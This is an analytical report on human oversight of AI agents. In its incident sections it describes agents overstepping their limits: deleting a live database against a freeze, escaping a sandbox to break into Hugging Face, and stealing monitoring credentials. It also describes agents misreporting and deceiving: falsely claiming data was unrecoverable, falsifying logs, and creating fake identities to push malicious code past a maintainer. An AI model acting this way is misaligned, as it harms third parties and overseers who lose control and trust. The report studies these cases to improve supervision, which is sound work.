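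## Why human attention fades and what could sustain it

People who supervise an automated system tend to lose the attention and skill they need to supervise it. Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago, and some researchers now argue that AI agents make it worse. There is good evidence that agents produce more than their users can read, and fairly good evidence that people review less carefully as they approve more. Evidence of lasting skill loss comes mostly from other technologies. Researchers have proposed many remedies but have tested few of them on people who supervise agents.

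### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who automate a process leave people with the tasks the designers could not automate. In an industrial plant, this usually meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed. A more advanced system can make the operator's contribution more important while giving them less practice.

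People lose skills they do not use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

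Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

The half-hour limit applies most directly to a person who watches an agent work for a whole afternoon. Someone who answers permission prompts has too much to look at instead of too little. But in both cases the dangerous event is rare, and the person has little reason to expect it at any given moment.

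### The argument about AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce more material than a person can read.
2. Repeated prompts dull the person's attention.
3. The person's skills decline through disuse.
4. Careless approvals feed back into training and make agents harder to supervise.

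The first two steps rest partly on data about agents, while the third rests mostly on data about other tools. The fourth is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of how much there can be to read. Researchers asked a team of five agents a trivia question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The record can also mislead, because the reasoning an agent writes down does not always reflect what drove its actions.

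Approval fatigue develops because nearly every prompt turns out to be harmless. A careful check takes time and usually changes nothing, so people get into the habit of clicking quickly to let the work continue. Automation bias can affect even the first prompt, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right. Both mechanisms fit Anthropic's experiment, in which testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start and an even larger share late in a session.

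The best field data on fading attention come from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, even though the proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

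These results fit approval fatigue but do not prove it. Some reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and so received better code that needed fewer comments. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether more faults got through as approvals rose.

Many people also get rid of the prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without a prompt. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

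The evidence of declining skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Neither group was supervising agents, and a change in brain activity does not establish a lasting loss of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also cite self-reports, including a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, which cannot show how common the problem is. A better test would measure how well developers find hidden faults before and after a year of heavy agent use, and compare them with developers who kept writing their own code.

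The feedback loop would work through training, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident, training may reward confident plans whether or not they are correct. Over time, agents could learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage people from looking closely. This is plausible because research on chatbots has found that users prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no case of an agent becoming harder to supervise this way. They also note a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. That would reduce the influence of tired users, although an AI judge could favour the same polished summaries.

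### What 17 developers do

Three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One of them, Samir Passi, also co-wrote the Data & Society report and the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so these sources are not fully independent.

The interviews show what each of the four kinds of oversight work involves:

- **Setting limits.** Some developers listed things the agent must never delete or kept a file of standing instructions for it. Others used the default settings.
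- **Planning together.** Developers drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. Some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves.
- **Monitoring.** They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.
- **Reviewing.** They talked about this most. One developer read and approved every line of code for important systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

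Review was difficult because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

They coped by taking four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why it is tempting | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan is much shorter than the code | The agent departs from the plan |
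| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are quick to read | The tests miss a requirement |
| Skimming the code, summary or reasoning | Large omissions stand out | The fault is small, or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer cannot easily judge the work | The agent makes a mistake that only an expert would recognise |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another felt reassured when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both tend to make the same mistakes.

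The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some of the shortcuts are still dangerous. For example, a reviewer who relied on passed tests would have missed the hidden faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

A sample of 17 can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Even a random sample of that size would have a 17% chance of missing a practice that one developer in ten follows. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through professional contacts and 12 of the participants worked at the researchers' own company. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, which partly explains why the four categories follow that order.

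The tasks were mostly small as well. On important commercial software, an agent typically worked for a few dozen seconds to a minute, so there was little to watch. Developers whose agents run for hours have more reason to monitor them, but they would also find the monitoring more tedious.

### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows what experts can find when they have time for careful review. The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary scientific tasks.

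In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed the check. A different fly could have given a badly wrong answer. The scientists found the error only when they looked at how the agent had produced the number.

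Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, first checked a simple graph of two legs. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong. He could check this in seconds, without reading the agent's log. But the graph would not reveal every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look normal.

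The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. Detailed instructions left it less room to choose a bad method, but one supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Detailed instructions also make the agent less useful to ordinary users, since a scientist who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating the work.

These cases come from one laboratory, where the scientists set out to find agents' mistakes. Most users have less time and want to use the result for something else. The scientists also examined the work afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously, so the leg graph illustrates how live monitoring might work but does not test it. Still, the example of the flies shows why a person who checks only the final answer can miss a serious fault, and why knowing the subject helps more than having a longer log.

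### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction and added a few of their own. The table applies five of them to the furniture shop.

| Remedy | How it could work at the shop | Tested with agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The owner writes down how many duplicates to expect before seeing the agent's 310 | Apparently not; researchers have tested similar methods with AI advice | Time, and users may dislike it |
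| Approving batches | The agent prepares its 42 edits, and the owner reviews them together before they take effect | Some products offer similar reviews, but their effect on catch rates is unclear | One careless click approves all 42 |
| Planting known errors | The owner occasionally gets a request to merge two obviously different customers, which cannot run | In one-off experiments, but apparently not as a routine | Surveillance and possible distrust |
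| Rotating staff | Two employees take turns reviewing, and each does some of the work by hand | Apparently not | Extra staff time and handovers |
| Separating the reviewer from whoever benefits | Someone with no stake in finishing quickly approves the deletion | Apparently not | A second person, who has to learn the task |

Recording a view first works against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The database actually contained 220 duplicates, so an owner who had written "about 200" would have had reason to question 310. Recording a view might also have helped the analysts who mostly chose whichever option their agent favoured. But the reviewer has to know enough to form a view, so this is little use on an unfamiliar subject.

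Reviewing edits in batches means fewer prompts and can make a pattern visible. A single merge of two people with the same phone number looks reasonable, but a list of 42 such merges might include several obvious couples. The agent has to hold the edits back until someone approves them, or the review comes too late. Some products ask people to approve a plan instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. Approving a plan also reduces prompts, but it protects the user only if the agent follows the plan.

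Narrower permissions are another way to reduce prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limited each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as certain files, instead of everything a tool could do. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often than with the ordinary design, but each approval gave the agent less access. This is promising because it makes the easy choice safer. But the study had only 16 participants, and an agent can still do harm within a narrow permission.

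Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of dangerous objects into X-rays of luggage. An employer could treat a missed test as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the firm Apollo Research has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what such systems flag.

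Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate. This concern is serious because real dangers are rare. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, roughly the rate in OpenAI's sample, and the company planted one error per hundred requests, about half of the dangerous requests would be tests. The company could limit the damage to trust by telling reviewers about each test immediately afterwards. This would also give them feedback, which may have helped participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

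Such tests record each employee's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest other measurements, such as how long people take to approve an action and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reporting results by team instead of by person would reduce the harm, but it would also make it harder to notice when one reviewer needs a break.

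People may also learn to satisfy the measurement, for example by waiting ten seconds before they click. Time can mislead even if nobody cheats. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the time before reviewers responded rose about 3.5-fold while they wrote fewer comments. An employer who tracked only time might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care, when the code may just have been waiting in a longer queue.

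Rotating reviewers can help them stay alert, but each new reviewer needs time to catch up. According to Bainbridge's paper, people watching a quiet display lose focus after about half an hour, and plant operators who ran a process by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state. If a reviewer of agents needs 15 minutes to catch up, changing reviewers every half hour would add 50% to the total reviewing time, while changing every two hours would add 12.5%. Rotation therefore suits short, separate requests better than a long project.

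Working by hand could preserve skills as well as attention. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, calls for regular work without AI and asks whether the reviewer could still do the job unaided. That question is a good practical test. But employers have to accept slower work while people practise, and nobody seems to have measured how much practice is enough.

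Having someone other than the user review an agent's actions addresses motivation. The user usually wants the agent to finish, and so has a reason to approve. An independent reviewer doesn't have this conflict but knows less about the task, and a small company may have nobody to spare. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers without the time and authority to halt an agent become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they could not prevent.

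Public documents contain little about how developers put such safeguards into practice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records for monitoring an agent's actions, but only six made clear at which points someone or something could stop the agent, and four described an independent check of its work. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

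### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions across a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

Agents are harder to supervise, but people can learn to do it better. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues found more faults after they saw how their earlier solutions had done. Ordinary work rarely provides such feedback. A user notices at once that a careful check took two minutes, but may never learn about a fault that a careless check missed. Without feedback on their mistakes, people will probably learn to check faster rather than more accurately.

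Another objection is that better tools will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no display can make up for a tiring schedule. The experiments support them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that made people faster but hardly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts, which helped a good deal, but many unsafe requests still got through.

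A stronger version of this objection is that tools should replace human attention instead of supporting it. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, but only as a supplement to human review. Anthropic's experiment favours the stronger version for routine actions. People would still need to test the automated reviewer, because Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm fails applies to it too.

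The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training AI systems on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if the people supplying them are tired.

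They are right that alignment is not yet good enough to justify removing people from high-stakes decisions. But better agents can reduce harm even if they make their supervisors worse. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 actions and its reviewer catches half, so five get through. If a better agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions and its bored reviewer catches only a tenth of them, 0.9 get through on average. Uncaught mistakes have fallen by more than 80%, even though the reviewer has almost stopped catching them. This is a good trade when mistakes are small and independent, but a bad one if the remaining mistakes are much more serious or the agent has learned which ones its reviewer will miss.

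## What incidents show about missing or late supervision

In most of the best-documented incidents, nobody was looking at the agents' work, unlike in the experiments above. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days breaking into another company's systems, and OpenAI realised this a week after the attack ended. Later that month, an agent that a British government institute was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It failed because a project maintainer rejected the code.

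| | Replit, July 2025 | Hugging Face, 8–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's own computers, 19 July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, 25–28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent had permission to do | Build an app with access to its live database, but change nothing during a freeze | Solve hacking exercises inside a closed test environment | The same | Solve a hacking exercise with open internet access |
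| Who was watching | The user, but not every command | Nobody followed the agents' work; security tools watched the network | A security monitoring tool | General security monitoring |
| When a person learned of it | After the deletion | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | The same day | The institute on 28 July; a maintainer on reviewing the code |
| What stopped it | Nothing, but a rollback restored the data | Hugging Face cut off access | OpenAI's staff ended the tests | The maintainer refused the code; the institute ended the tests |
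| Would a required approval have prevented it? | Probably | Only if the agents could not get around it | Only if the agents could not get around it | It did prevent the most serious action |

### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent to people who want to build software without writing the code themselves. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

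Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to a language model, which might not follow it. The software around the model did not enforce the freeze, so it ran the deletion like any other command. A permission prompt would have held the command until he answered, and he would probably have refused, since he had forbidden all changes. But the prompt would have needed to show that the command affected the live database, and after days of approving harmless commands, he might have missed that warning.

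Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything. With separate databases, a mistaken deletion during development destroys only a copy. In the planning mode, the software itself enforces a freeze. Unlike an extra prompt, both changes protect a user who isn't paying attention.

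The agent's false statement about the rollback is a further problem because a person who learns of the damage from the agent that caused it may give up on recoverable data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. It instructed each agent to attack a particular program through a particular flaw and not to use other methods.

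Some of the exercises were probably impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their exercise looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service, and then used the same service to reach the internet. By 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the test.

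In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

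Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a person, and no agent alerted anyone. Some agents reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone. A company could cheaply give agents a channel for reporting problems, although these agents might not have used it.

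The agents did ask each other for approval. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent complied, but the wider attack continued. An approver that shares the other agents' goal may object to one action and still allow a much worse one.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief UK. The company stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

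By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### The warnings OpenAI's staff received

OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
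|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not recognise the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service | Took the service offline, closed the gap and resumed the tests on 7 July |
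| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff on call on 27 June received an alert two weeks before the break-in and had the power to stop the test, but they apparently did not understand how serious the behaviour was. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but not enough epistemic access. Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later tests and found new flaws. But it could have led staff to investigate the message board sooner.

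Wijk and colleagues report that on 7 July OpenAI approved restarting the tests, which then led to the attack. A law requiring such approval would have changed nothing unless it also required the approver to know what the agents had done in earlier runs.

Nobody could have approved every action, because the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours to read 1,300 of them.

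Requiring approval only for internet access would have given reviewers far less to read, but the agents could have bypassed an approval step placed where OpenAI's sandbox already blocked direct internet access, because they found a way around that block. An approval rule therefore depends on a technical barrier that holds the action until a person answers.

OpenAI argues that automated checks would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the automated reviewer it offers to Codex customers flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made both assessments after it knew what to look for. Alerts also help only if they change what people do, and the alert on 27 June did not. OpenAI has since expanded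 its internal monitoring and set stricter rules for responding to alerts.

The account of these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their investigation did not cover its safeguards or its response. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they are a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

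### The events of 19 July

The attack on OpenAI's own computers was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, agents in one test used a publicly known flaw to escape their restricted environment and get into connected systems. In another test, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access to the shared service, and then reached part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

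OpenAI's agents created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and a monitor is much less useful if the agents it watches can get its credentials.

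A security alert the same day led staff to investigate and stop the tests. The response was much faster than the one to the Hugging Face attack, but it still came after the agents had gained access.

Late discovery of the first attack made the second one easier. If OpenAI had known by 13 July what its agents were doing, it could have removed the leftover material before other agents found it. Late supervision can therefore allow one harm to continue and also make later harm easier, because the next agent may start from what the last one left behind.

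Stopping the agents completely took longer than stopping the tests. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 areas of the shared service that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every job using the research models involved, but they found and stopped another on 29 July. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't rely on a stop button unless it knows where all of them are.

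### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it constantly oversaw such tests.

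An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The alert of 27 June is probably the state's best evidence on oversight, because OpenAI confirms it in its own report. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. That helps OpenAI argue that nobody could have predicted hundreds of agents cooperating, but it helps less on the question of whether agents that had already reached the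 internet without permission might do so again.

The state is asking the court to end the alleged practices and to order the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits. It also wants each defendant to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The orders to end the practices and the claim on profits could therefore matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

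The case concerns general duties not to mislead or endanger the public. A ruling against OpenAI would give companies a reason to supervise their tests more closely, but it would not necessarily require a person to approve an agent's actions.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July 2026 it ran agents through a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

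AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

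In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

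The refusal prevented the harm but did not stop the agent, which considered continuing under a new identity. The behaviour had started on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not stop it until 28 July, after general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the tests as they ran, and says it is now adding some. It will also require staff to justify giving agents internet access.

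Of the incidents here, this one best supports requiring human approval. The project's permissions kept the agent from adding the code itself and gave it no easy way around the maintainer's judgement, so it had to persuade someone who could. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents had stolen credentials and did not have to ask anyone.

The maintainer also had advantages that most users answering permission prompts lack. Maintainers usually know their project well and have little to gain from accepting a stranger's change. They can leave a proposal unanswered for days, because nothing happens until they act. It isn't surprising that the maintainer did better than most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

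One refusal is still weak evidence of how reliable maintainers are. An agent can also try many projects, and it needs only one approval. If each maintainer had a 90% chance of refusing malicious code, an agent that approached 20 projects would have an 88% chance of getting it into at least one. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

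People also stopped the agents in the other 2026 incidents, but only after the agents had broken into real systems. Only the maintainer's decision came before the harm. This supports requiring approval before an agent's work enters a system that other people depend on.

Some of the most useful supervision would have been to check, before the agents started, that each exercise had a permitted solution. Both OpenAI and AISI unintentionally gave agents exercises that were impossible, or that appeared impossible within the rules, and both think this contributed to the behaviour. Checking the exercises is much easier than watching thousands of agents for attempts to break the rules. It would not be enough by itself, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

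### How common such incidents are

Case reports cannot show how often agents cause harm, because companies publish neither all the incidents nor the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even a complete count would not give the rate without the number of runs. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs but 0.0008% in ten million.

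Other counts are larger but harder to interpret, because they may combine serious break-ins with minor rule-breaking. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI developers, cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which their models acted without human intervention.

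AISI's figure of 10 in 122 (8%) is more useful because the institute reviewed every run. But it comes from a single challenge, run with safety filters off and open internet access, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agent tasks go wrong in this way.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. AI laboratories deliberately test their most capable models on dangerous tasks, and they have the logs and specialists to investigate incidents. The furniture shop has no such logs or specialists, and might blame a missing customer on a clerical error. The Replit case became widely known because the affected customer was already posting about the agent.

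The biggest gap in incident reports is that they leave out most of the harm people prevented. A user who refuses a dangerous command seldom reports it, and nobody else would notice. Some of the refusals in Claude Code's usage records may have saved a database. Incident reports therefore make human oversight look worse than it is. They also leave out harm that nobody has discovered.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If companies also recorded how many runs took place, which actions a person or an automated reviewer blocked, and how long each problem lasted before anyone noticed, outsiders could use those figures to compare supervised and unsupervised agents on similar tasks.

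## How AI companies supervise the agents they use themselves

AI companies now give agents a large share of their own research work, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its software selected about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer examination, and that people reviewed about 50 of them. Staff at the leading companies still choose what to research and decide whether to release a model, but they see only a small part of what their agents do in between.

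### Why internal use matters

Internal deployment is an AI company's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. Staff usually get a new model before customers do, so they are also the first to encounter its faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Its persistence made it useful on hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

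Internal agents can also damage the company's future models, which a customer's agent cannot do. The engineering work behind a leading model includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An agent that helps with this work could introduce a fault into the next model, and the fault might then reach every customer. The furniture shop's agent could damage only the records of the shop and its customers.

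In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that they will do so. But a few weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before the company realised, which makes METR's concern hard to dismiss.

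### Which rules apply inside a company

Most of the rules discussed earlier require little oversight of the agents that AI companies use themselves. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of an agent that ranks an AI company's job applicants, but usually not of one that rewrites the company's training code.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using those models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks. The law lets each company decide how to supervise its models. Its threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and an agent that spoiled a colleague's experiment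 would fall far below it.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports on cases from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). OpenAI also thinks the law should require AI companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Outsiders would learn more about internal agents from these measures, but neither measure requires a person to supervise the agents.

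Anthropic's risk reports are more detailed, but METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Such a speedup matters for oversight because staff could lose track of what agents are doing long before AI can replace all human researchers.

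### How much work the agents do

Three companies have published figures on delegation:

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | Code, however closely a person directed the work |
| Anthropic | Claude led an estimated 26% of AI research and development in August 2026 | Work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised |
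| OpenAI | Agents finished unaided an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, in October 2026 | Only tasks that researchers had given to agents |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as of October 2026 | Code changes, not research tasks |

The 26% figure was under 1% in February, and the 46% figure was 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The Google DeepMind figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

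These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies because each measure could classify the same work differently. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training setting helps. The agent writes all the code but misunderstands the goal, so the researcher corrects its plan halfway through, and the agent then finishes the job. A count of code contributions would attribute all of the work to AI. OpenAI's measure would count the task as one the agent did not finish unaided, and Google DeepMind's would count the change as one that needed a person to steer it. Anthropic's index might classify the job as collaboration and leave it out of the 26%.

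OpenAI's success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If a team gives agents 40 of its 100 tasks, a success rate of 46% means that agents finish about 18 without help. If the team delegates 80 tasks and the rate falls to 35%, agents finish 28, so they do more work alone despite the lower rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

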